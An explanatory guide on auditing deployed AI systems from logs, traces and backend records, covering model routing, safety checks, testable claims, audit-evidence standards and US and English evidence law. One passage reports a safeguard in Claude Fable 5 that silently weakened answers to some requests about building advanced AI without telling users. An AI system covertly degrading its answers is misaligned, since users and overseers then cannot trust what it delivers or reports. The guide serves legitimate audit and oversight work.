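# Auditing deployed AI systems from logs and backend traces

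## What one request records, from the screen to the server

Auditing a deployed AI system from its logs means checking what a company says about the system against the records its servers write while people use it. The company might say that a certain model answers paying customers, or that every message goes through a safety check. Users can seldom test such claims themselves because they see only the interface, the part of the product shown on the screen. The backend, the servers and software behind the interface, produces the answer. Nearly every step in the backend can leave a record, and most of those records stay with the company.

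### The model, the system and the product

A model is a trained program that takes in text and puts out text. Few people use one on its own; companies build a system around it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call the parts of that system components: safety filters, retrieval systems, stored user preferences, and the system prompt (instructions the operator adds to a conversation, which the user usually doesn't see). The product is what the company sells.

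Product names and models do not match one to one. Anthropic states in a published system prompt that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable is generally available and has extra safety measures, while Mythos lacks those measures and is available only to approved organisations. One name can also cover two models. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the menu entry "GPT-6" stands for GPT-6 Sol at four of its five thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the fifth.

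*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems answered identical questions through the chat interface and through the API, the programming interface that software uses to query a model. Over nine benchmarks, the API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but the gap varied widely. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chat product. On a few tests, the chat product scored higher. The researchers could not confirm that both routes used the same version of the model, so some of the gap may come from the model itself. Either way, an auditor cannot assume that an API result also holds for the chat product. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) treats the ChatGPT website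 and the API as two whole systems, each with its own prompts, search and moderation.

### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a quiet hotel in Lyon for the first weekend of May and put the dates in a calendar. The browser or app sends the text and the name of the model the user picked to a gateway, the entry point to the company's servers. The gateway checks the login and subscription, and may also place the account in a test group that gets a slightly different version of the product. The gateway is a natural place to attach a correlation identifier, a code that appears in every later record of the request so that someone can join the records.

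A router then decides which model answers, and the user's menu choice is only one input. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may continue with another model once a user reaches a usage limit, and that it can also switch models automatically for safety, as it has since the company introduced a safety router in 2025.

Next, software assembles the text that the model will receive, of which the sentence about Lyon is a small part. The system prompt goes first, and stored memories, custom instructions and earlier turns of the conversation may follow. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. The company does not publish the versions used with web search on, so the prompt behind the hotel request would be unpublished.

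The model processes the assembled text and can output an answer or a request to search the web or use a tool, such as the calendar. If it makes a request, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop can repeat many times, so the order in the table below is simplified.

Safety checks can run at several points along the way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that automated checks run on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. They cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a hotel's web page could in principle trigger a block that the user did nothing to cause. Finally, the interface formats and displays the answer.

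| Step | Record it can leave | Who holds it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or app | Text typed, time, model picked | User's device; the company | All of it |
| Gateway | Account, plan, test group, correlation identifier | The company | Nothing, or an error message |
| Router | Model requested, model chosen, reason | The company | Sometimes a label or notice |
| Assembly of prompt and memory | Prompt version, memories added, full text sent | The company | Settings and saved memories, rarely the full text |
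| Web search | Queries, addresses found, pages opened | The company; the search supplier | Citations |
| Model | Model identifier, settings, amount of text in and out | Whoever runs the model | The answer, perhaps a summary of the reasoning |
| Tool call | Tool name, input, result | The company; the tool's operator | A status line, or the effect (a calendar entry) |
| Safety checks and output filters | Score, category, decision | The company | Nothing if the text passes; otherwise perhaps a notice |
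| Display | Final text, saved chat history | User's device; the company | The finished answer |

These are records that a system can write. What a particular company does write, and for how long it keeps it, varies.

The table also treats "the company" as one party, though it is often several. Neumann and Singh describe a customer service chatbot for which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and a client's developer adds safety rules and company knowledge. Each can generally see only the part it manages. A retailer could therefore give an auditor all its logs without including any record of what happened on the model provider's servers.

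An outside tester can see even less. Wang and colleagues divide a request's path into nine layers and describe what an outside tester can do about each. A tester can hold some layers fixed, for instance by sending the same plain text, and can vary others, such as the system prompt used with the API. They could not reach the serving machinery that schedules and batches requests, or the exact version of the model. They also could not rule out hidden routing, although they found no significant effect when they rotated the tests across several accounts.

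### Logs, traces and audit records

A log is a time-stamped list of events that a system records as it runs. The gateway may keep one log and the router another, each mixing entries from thousands of users. A trace is the linked set of records for every step taken to handle one request. With a trace, an auditor can follow the Lyon message from arrival to answer without searching through unrelated entries.

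OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for traces, describes what a trace can contain (a "span" is the record of a single step). It has one field for the model the software requested and another for the model that answered, so a switch is visible if both are filled in, but the standard only recommends filling in the second. It also leaves out the messages and system instructions unless the operator opts in, because they may well contain sensitive information. A trace can therefore conform to the standard and lack both the words of the conversation and the name of the model that answered.

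Engineers keep logs and traces mainly to find out why something broke. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, separates this kind of record-keeping from audit, which produces evidence for people who must judge, perhaps much later, what a system did and under whose authority. An audit record is a log entry with a fixed format and protection against alteration, kept for that purpose. Tallam lists four differences:

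- Every audit record follows the same format, whereas a log entry takes whatever form the programmer gave it.
- The system produces an audit record for every decision by design. A log entry exists only if a developer thought to write one.
- A cryptographic seal makes later changes to an audit record detectable.
- An auditor who obtains only some of the records can still put limits on what happened, because each record carries its own context and points to its neighbours, including missing ones.

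The last property is demanding. Tallam found that it held in all of a thousand synthetic workflows, but has not yet tested the full design on a live agent. Tallam also observes that production AI systems mostly just tag an ordinary stream of logs for compliance, so someone who asks a company for its "audit logs" should probably expect ordinary logs.

In that case, the missing information is often what authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows a message was sent, but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the sending. If the assistant had gone on to book the room in Lyon, its trace might contain the booking call but no evidence that the traveller first saw the final price and the cancellation terms.

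*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that good monitoring dashboards, which some engineers consider a sufficient audit, do not establish who was responsible for an action or whether anyone has since changed the record. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the question. An ordinary log may well be enough to establish which model answered on a given day, provided nobody had both a reason and an opportunity to alter it, but it is probably not enough to establish who approved a payment.

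Keeping everything is not the remedy either, because rich logs expose private messages, passwords and employees' work to people who don't need to see them, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* also points out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a limit on access in its definition of auditability, which requires that *authorised* parties remain able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions.

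### Who audits, and what they start with

Company staff start with the most access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes it as white-box, which means that staff can examine the inside of the system, including its training data. Independent auditors, whom the company typically hires, tend to get grey-box access, which consists of documentation and tests under controlled conditions. Regulators have white-box or grey-box access and may review logs as well as documents. At first, though, a regulator usually has only a legal power to request records, which come later if at all.

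Researchers and civil society groups have black-box access. They send inputs, look at outputs, and draw on what the company has published. Users have the same access, plus the history of their own conversations, which may include the disputed exchange. The scheme of Vadlamani and colleagues does not include litigants, who begin much as users do, with saved chats, screenshots and public statements, and rely on a court to order the company to produce the rest.

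The people who can see the most of the records work for the company whose statements are being tested. The most independent auditors often start with little more than screenshots.

### Why a screenshot is not enough

A screenshot is worth keeping because it records what the user saw, which can be compared with backend records to find discrepancies, meaning disagreements between two sources about the same event. It is weak evidence of what happened in the backend, because many different sequences of backend events can produce the same screen, and the screenshot alone can't distinguish them.

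A screenshot may not show which model answered a request. "GPT-6" in the ChatGPT menu covers two models, and the thinking level determines which one is used, so a screenshot must include the level to identify the model. With the earlier GPT-5.5, a switch between models could leave no sign on the screen. OpenAI noted that when ChatGPT moved a request from its fast model to its slower reasoning model, it might not display the reasoning if it was brief. Anthropic shows switches more clearly. After a safety check moves a Fable conversation to another model, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. But the label is the company's own claim, which an audit still needs to test. Even a correct name may not identify the version, because *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies make many updates silently.

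The screen can also omit pages that the assistant consulted during a search. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the citations in an answer, which cover only the most relevant references, from a separate and often longer list of every address the model consulted. If the answer about Lyon cites three hotels, the user cannot tell from the screen whether the assistant also opened, and dropped, a page of complaints about noise at one of them. A developer who requests the full list through the API can find that page's address, but the address does not preserve what the page said that day.

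Safety checks are even harder to see, because the screen looks the same whether a check passed a message or never ran. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, users also couldn't see when one of its safeguards had been triggered. The safeguard weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without notifying the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after researchers protested. The researchers had learned of it from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic soon revised that document as well. The changelog entry for 11 June in its *System Card* (2026), two days after the first release, records that a previous version had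 described the initial safeguards.

The backend can hold a much better record of a safety check than the screen does. When a check declines a request made to Claude through the API, the developer receives a response marked as a refusal, with a category that names the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that when the company's systems flag a consumer chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the messages for up to two years and the safety classifier scores for up to seven. After two years, an auditor may therefore find the scores for a chat but not its messages.

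## Turning a claim into a test, and deciding what evidence is enough

When a company deletes a chat's messages but keeps its safety score, the score can show that a check ran on the chat, but not that the check judged it correctly, because nobody can reread the messages. An auditor therefore has to work out what a company is claiming before deciding which records to request, and companies rarely write their statements to be tested.

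### Five types of claim

A claim is testable if the auditor can name in advance a record that would show it to be false. That record depends mostly on the type of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | Record that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model runs | "Paying customers get our largest model" | A paying customer's trace in which another model's identifier stands beside the answer |
| How the system behaves | "The assistant gives a crisis line number whenever a user mentions suicide" | The stored text of such a message and of an answer with no number in it |
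| Whether a process took place | "A safety check reads every answer before the user does" | A trace with no entry for the check, or with one later than the time of display |
| How often something happens | "Fewer than one answer in a thousand comes from the backup model" | A count of all answers in the period, and of those from the backup model |
| That something never happens | "No employee reads customers' chats" | One access-log entry for an employee opening a chat |

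An auditor testing a claim about which model runs needs the identifier of the model that answered, not the one requested. Even that identifier supports little more than a claim about the model's name, because a company can update a model without renaming it.

Testing a claim about an AI system's behaviour requires the conversation text, which many traces leave out. A person or machine must also classify each answer, for example by whether it mentions suicide, and two careful auditors can disagree about the same answer.

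A claim about a process, such as that a safety check runs on every answer, is hard to test when a trace has no entry for the check. The check may never have run, or it may have run and the system lost the entry. The missing entry refutes the claim only if the auditor has established that the check always leaves an entry when it runs, for example by following test messages through the system. A full set of entries shows only that the check ran, and it may have approved every answer.

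A claim about frequency depends on two counts, and the total that the company measures against is the more open to dispute. For example, Anthropic's figure for the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 was 0.03% of traffic. Traffic could mean messages, conversations or users, and 0.03% of all traffic could still have been a considerable share of the requests about building advanced AI.

One genuine counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens, but no number of log entries without one can prove the claim, because the system may not log that kind of event. A control that prevents the event provides better support. For the claim that employees never open chats, a reliable history of permission settings showing that no employee's account had permission to do so during the whole period is much stronger evidence than a search that found no cases.

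### An invented example

In an invented case, a support assistant handles 2,000,000 messages a month. Its operator claims that at least 99% of messages flagged for self-harm are answered by a safety-tuned model, one with extra training for such conversations. The log for the month holds 1,994,000 messages. The operator's classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, flagged 10,000 of them, and the router sent 9,960 of those to the safety-tuned model.

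The arithmetic favours the operator. 9,960 out of 10,000 is 99.6%, and the claim would have survived 100 misses where the log has 40. (The 6,000 messages missing from the log are a separate problem.) But the operator's sentence contains several terms that someone has to define before the count means anything:

- **Flagged.** The 10,000 are the messages that the operator's own classifier picked out. Suppose that trained readers would have found 12,000 messages from people at risk, including all of the 10,000, and that the other 2,000 went to the ordinary model. The safety-tuned model then received 83% of the messages from people at risk, and the operator's claim would still be true.
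- **Answered.** The log entry shows where the router sent the message. If the safety-tuned model timed out and a backup replied, the entry would look the same. Only the identifier attached to the answer settles the matter.
- **Safety-tuned.** Without a fixed list of model identifiers, the operator could stretch the label after seeing the result.
- **At least 99%.** The figure could apply to the month as a whole, to each day, or to each group of users. If all 40 misses fell among 400 flagged messages in Spanish, Spanish speakers got 90%.

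A testable version might cover all messages received in the month that the classifier flagged for self-harm, and require that at least 99% of them have a final answer whose model identifier is on a list the operator provided before the month began. A flagged message with no model identifier recorded for its final answer counts as a miss. This rule is strict on the operator, and an auditor could reasonably choose a more lenient one, but should do so before looking at the data.

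The restated claim is about frequency, but it also depends on the listed models being safety-tuned and on the classifier having run on every message. Those are claims of other types, and an auditor who tests only the percentage leaves both unchecked.

### The COMPAS dispute

The dispute over COMPAS shows what happens when nobody sets the criterion first. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some US courts use its scores. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica took this gap in false positive rates as evidence of racial bias.

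The developer, Northpointe, answered with a different criterion, calibration, under which a score is fair if it corresponds to the same chance of reoffending whoever receives it. The tool did much better by that measure. Of the defendants it rated as higher risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants went on to reoffend.

Both sides could be right because the two groups reoffended at different rates in the data. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and 500 reoffend in the first and 300 in the second. A tool flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, so a flag means the same in both. In the first group it flags 583 people, including 233 who don't reoffend, which is 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second it flags 350 people, including 140 who don't reoffend, which is 20% of the 700 non-reoffenders.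 The tool is equally calibrated for both groups, but its false positive rates are unequal. When the underlying rates differ, an imperfect tool can't in general equalise both measures, even with more data.

Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool called AVOIR validated both sides' claims, each under its own definition of fairness. They conclude that audits of the same data can reach conflicting results unless someone specifies the criterion. Fairness has some official measures, such as the four-fifths rule, under which US employment regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Safety has fewer, and Vadlamani and colleagues write that much safety research works on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

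The support assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its operator would naturally count flagged messages, while a bereaved family's lawyer would count messages from people at risk. The two counts give 99.6% and 83%, and nothing in the log shows which figure to use. An auditor can report both, or report one and explain the choice, but reporting only that "the claim is true" would hide the most important decision, which was which messages to count.

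### What financial auditors count as evidence

Financial auditors have long had to judge a company largely from its own records, and two of their standards carry over well to auditing AI systems from logs. ISA 500 is the international standard on audit evidence, and AS 1105 is its counterpart from the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Both require evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. More evidence does not necessarily make up for poor quality. For example, collecting more entries from a faulty logger does not correct the errors in them.

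Under AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. To check whether the 9,960 claimed routings happened, an auditor picks entries from the log and looks for a matching trace on the model's servers. This procedure can't find flagged messages that are missing from the log. To find those, the auditor has to start from another source, such as chats that users saved, and look for each one in the log.

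AS 1105 roughly ranks evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally better than evidence from inside the company, and inside evidence is better when the company has effective controls over it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is better than evidence they get second-hand, and originals are better than copies. For the support assistant, a spreadsheet that an engineer exported and emailed would rank low, and a query that the auditor ran on the logging database would rank higher. If the operator rents its safety-tuned model from another company, that company's count of calls to the model might rank higher still.

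The most useful rule to borrow from financial auditing is probably the duty to test information that the audited company produced. ISA 500 requires auditors to evaluate whether such information is reliable, precise and detailed enough for their purpose, and to get evidence, as necessary, that it is accurate and complete. A column that reads "safety model: yes" is not precise enough if the auditor needs to know which model was used. AS 1105 lets auditors test either the information or the company's controls over it. For a routing log, testing the controls could mean checking who can change the logging code, whether anyone reviews those changes, and whether a failed write to the log raises an alarm.

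A 2024 amendment to AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company receives from an outside source and passes on to its auditor. For audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must either test whether the company altered it or test the relevant controls. This is also relevant when the operator of an AI system forwards a model provider's usage report, because the operator could have edited it.

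Both standards allow auditors to question staff, but under AS 1105 the answers alone are not sufficient evidence. A staff member's statement that "the router always does that" is therefore a lead for the auditor to follow up.

The analogy is weaker for routing decisions because they happen inside one company's servers and have no counterparty to confirm them. Most entries in a company's accounts do have one, such as a customer with a copy of the invoice or a bank that will confirm a balance, but the user whose message was routed usually never learns of the decision. AI auditors may therefore have to rely more than financial auditors do on controls and on their own test messages.

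### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor also has to state how much confidence a conclusion deserves. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion that the operator's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively, reporting that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

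The two sentences sound alike to an outsider and are easily confused in a press release. In the invented case, limited assurance might involve interviewing the engineers, recomputing the 99.6% from an export and asking about any unusual days. Reasonable assurance would also call for tests of the logging controls, a comparison with outside counts and a sample of messages traced from arrival to answer, with the sampling error stated. ISAE 3000 attaches no percentage to either level, but it requires limited assurance to be meaningful, which means raising the reader's confidence by more than a trivial amount. The AI Assurance Levels, a newer scheme for AI developers, tie the confidence an audit can offer to the access its auditors have.

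Before accepting the work, the practitioner has to judge whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. This checklist can help avoid another dispute like the one over COMPAS. A criterion that counts only flagged messages may be incomplete if readers will take the count as a statement about people at risk, and a criterion that the operator chose after seeing the results is unlikely to be neutral.

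The auditor also has to decide what counts as material. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the people who rely on the report. If the router had sent 9,890 flagged messages to the safety-tuned model, the operator would have missed its 99% figure by ten messages. An error of that proportion would often not matter in a large company's accounts, but here each message may come from someone in danger, so the auditor should decide beforehand whether a near miss is a failure.

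Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who can't get enough evidence on some point may not simply accept less. If the possible effect is material but contained, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion, which approves the statement except for that point. If the possible effect is pervasive, the practitioner disclaims, meaning they give no conclusion. An adverse conclusion, by contrast, requires evidence that the statement is wrong.

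### Audit opinions under EU law

European law has turned these ideas into fixed labels for one class of companies. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 governs how auditors carry it out. They must reach a conclusion on each legal obligation, with reasonable assurance, and choose among three:

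- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but that the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the company used.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a company that broke one duty gets the same opinion as a company that broke twenty. The overall opinion is therefore a poor summary, and a reader needs to read the individual conclusions.

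The middle label would suit the support assistant. Its 99.6% result met the operator's 99% threshold, but the operator chose both that threshold and the definition of "flagged". An auditor could approve the result and still comment on those choices.

None of the three labels covers cases where the auditor could not tell. In those cases, the Digital Services Act requires the auditor to explain in the report which elements it could not audit, or why it could not express an opinion. Readers need this explanation because they should judge a company that refused to hand over its logs quite differently from one whose logs had a gap.

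### What US federal courts require

Some audits end in court, where the standard for evidence differs from an auditor's. In a US jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see a record, and the jury then decides how much to believe it. The party offering the record must usually persuade the judge that the facts required for admission are more likely true than not. The Supreme Court confirmed that standard in 1987. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, voted unanimously in May to propose adding it to the text of Rule 104(a). The standard is lower than reasonable assurance, so a judge may admit a log that is too weak to support an auditor's opinion.

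Four existing rules do most of the work for logs:

- **Rule 803(6)** is the business records exception to the ban on hearsay (a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true). Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied its contents, at or near the time. The business must have kept it in the course of regular activity, and must make such records as a regular practice. The other side can still keep it out by showing that its source or preparation looks untrustworthy.
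- **Rule 901(b)(9)** lets a party authenticate a system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result.
- **Rule 902(13)** lets a qualified person's written certificate do this in place of a live witness, provided that the other side gets notice.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers copies of data. The certificate confirms that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hash values, short codes computed from the data that change if the data change.

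A certificate under the last two rules establishes only that a log is authentic. An authentic router log can still be wrong about which model answered, and the opposing party can argue that it is.

A record is more likely to qualify for the business records exception to the hearsay rule if it was made routinely. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident as a business record, because its main use was in litigation rather than in running a railway. A routing log that the system writes every day is much more likely to qualify than a summary that an employee typed up after a complaint. Many courts go further and hold that a purely automatic entry isn't hearsay at all, since no person made a statement. The Advisory Committee reasons similarly about AI output, arguing that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and that nobody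 can cross-examine an AI process.

Critics of Rule 901(b)(9) object that its wording confuses whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on how federal courts used the rule between January 2020 and April 2026, the committee's reporter discussed abolishing it in an October 2025 memo. The reporter warned that abolition could make it harder to authenticate simple machine-made evidence, which would presumably include most server logs.

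Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output offered without an expert to the same reliability standards as a human expert's opinion. Those standards, set by Rule 702, include sufficient data and reliable methods. Without the new rule, a party could avoid them by offering the output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who only ran the system. In the redraft that the Advisory Committee preferred in May 2026, the party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and a judge could accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". The redraft also requires notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated", which most commenters found too broad, with "artificial intelligence".

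The rule is not in force. Public commenters disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Some wanted to wait, but many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that AI output is already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee recommended no action for the time being. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee, the next body up, sent the draft back for further study in June 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the draft is needed. As of May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

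If something like the redraft does become law, entries in the same log could face different requirements. An entry showing that the router sent a message to a particular model records an event, and Rule 902(13) seems adequate for it. The self-harm flag is a classifier's prediction, but an operator who offers the 10,000 flags only to show what the system flagged is still proving an event. If the operator offers them to show how many users were at risk, it is using the classifier much like an expert witness and would arguably need to prove that the classifier works.

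### The English presumption and the Post Office

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the government explained in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), its call for views on changing the rule.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to make computer evidence inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (Christie, 2023) recounts how the Law Commission, which reviews English law, provisionally proposed in 1995 to repeal the section without replacing it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption that computers work properly took its place. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that civil law also lost its equivalent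 of section 69, but no presumption replaced it.

Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes a low threshold for challenging that presumption. Once a challenge succeeds, the party relying on the record has to prove that its source was sound, and in a criminal trial must do so to the criminal standard. But a defendant needs some evidence of a fault to bring the challenge, and the other side usually has that evidence.

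From 1999, the UK Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches because its Horizon computer system showed money missing from their accounts. Mayer Brown reports that more than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting by 2015. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The accused had been in no position to show this earlier. According to Computer Weekly, they had to show how the system was unreliable without having access to it, while the Post Office, whose contractor Fujitsu ran Horizon, had no matching duty to disclose what might be wrong.

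The presumption's role in the Post Office prosecutions is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, says the Post Office relied on it. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. DIGIT reported that the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new rule on computers would not have fixed. These accounts are compatible. Even if nobody cites a presumption, it determines what the prosecutor doesn't have to prove, and it does the most damage when the party with the error records withholds them. In any case, an auditor should not presume that a system works correctly. ISA 500 and AS 1105 require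 auditors to test a company's own records before relying on them, and the operator's list of known faults is an obvious record to request.

Reform has been slow. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Citing a ministerial letter, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He argued that courts in those countries had continued to function. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March 2026, trusting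 the minister to pursue the matter through the rules of criminal procedure.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has been cautious. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish that the computer worked in every case with computer output. That would be a reasonable objection to a return to section 69, but it is a weaker objection to the withdrawn amendment, because the amendment would have admitted an unchallenged log without further proof.

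The committee approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. It concerns complying with the existing conditions for hearsay when one computer system holds both what people entered and what the machine recorded automatically. For an AI product, the draft would separate an engineer's note about an outage from the router's automatic entries. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, changed neither Part 20 of the rules, which covers hearsay, nor the presumption.

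In the March debate, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". Lord Beamish said that users of Capture, the system that preceded Horizon, had faced this problem. The Post Office had said it held no information on Capture, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward.

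## Getting access to the records and having them preserved

An AI company might say, as the Post Office did about Capture, that it holds no information. This could be true, because the company's servers delete many records on a schedule. An auditor's first step is therefore to send a preservation request, a letter asking the company to stop deleting records relevant to a claim. The letter should go out before any negotiation over who may read the records, because negotiations can take years and some logs are kept for only 30 days.

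### What to ask the company to keep

An engineer should be able to act on the request without guessing what it covers. In the invented case of the support assistant, whose operator claims to send at least 99% of flagged messages to a safety-tuned model, the letter might name the month in question and ask for:

- the routing log and the classifier's scores
- the traces, including the identifier of the model that gave each final answer
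- the list of models that the operator called safety-tuned at the time
- the gateway's count of incoming messages, without which nobody could later show that 6,000 messages are missing from the log

If the operator rents its model, a second letter should go to the company that hosts it, which may delete its records sooner than the operator does. Both letters should ask for the date deletion stopped and what had been deleted by then. A request for "all logs" is easier to refuse than a narrower one, and it would make the company keep private conversations unrelated to the claim.

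In *Discoverability of AI Data*, Susskind (2026) advises lawyers to ask their clients who uses AI tools, which tools they use and where the data is stored. Susskind also suggests that letters telling clients to keep evidence explicitly mention chat histories. An auditor can use both ideas, since staff may easily forget the records left by a note-taking tool that runs in the background.

A researcher's letter asking for records to be preserved has no legal force, but one from someone likely to sue has some, at least in the United States. Federal courts there expect a party to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If a party destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party.

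Some regulators can order companies to preserve records. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot, Grok, until the end of the year. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that the order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation of Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, according to PPC Land (2026).

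### Five forms of access

Once the records are preserved, the auditor needs access to them, and each form of access leaves the company some control over what the auditor finds.

| Form of access | What the auditor can examine | What the company can still filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | New answers to the auditor's own messages | The whole backend; it may also treat an account differently if it recognises a tester |
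| Export | Files that company staff prepared | Rows, columns, dates and whole conversations |
| Secure room | Records on a computer that the company controls | What staff load onto the computer, and which notes may leave the room |
| Query that the auditor writes and the company runs | The answer to a question put to the full log | Which copy of the log the query runs on, and the result on its way back |
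| Direct read access | The stored records, in any order | What the system writes in the first place, and any tables that the auditor's account cannot open |

Suppose the support assistant's operator exports its 10,000 flagged messages. The auditor can recompute the 99.6% but learns nothing about the other messages that month. If the auditor instead writes a query that counts every entry in the log, the result is 1,994,000, and comparing it with the gateway's count shows that 6,000 messages are missing. With direct read access, the auditor could also check whether the missing messages all arrived on one night, and then look at what else the servers recorded that night.

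An engineer preparing an export might sensibly filter out failed requests to keep the file tidy, with no intent to mislead. But those requests could include the cases the auditor needs, in which the safety-tuned model timed out and a backup replied. An auditor who has to accept an export should therefore ask for the query that produced it and the number of records it left out.

When the company runs the auditor's query, staff who see the query beforehand could in principle prepare the data to suit it. It is safer for the company to freeze a copy of the log before the auditor hands over the query, and for the auditor to watch the query run.

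*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that company takeovers already use secure rooms. A buyer's "clean team" reads the seller's confidential records in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors of AI companies could work in a similar way, on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Brundage and colleagues add that the environment should also stop the company from observing or influencing the auditor's tests. That is harder to arrange when the company owns the room. One technical solution is a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a computation so that neither side can see the other's secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has tested its enclave software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems not in live use.

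### The EU's Digital Services Act

Few companies would volunteer direct read access, so auditors depend heavily on what the law can compel. In the EU, the Digital Services Act grants the broadest rights to a company's records, though the strongest of these rights apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

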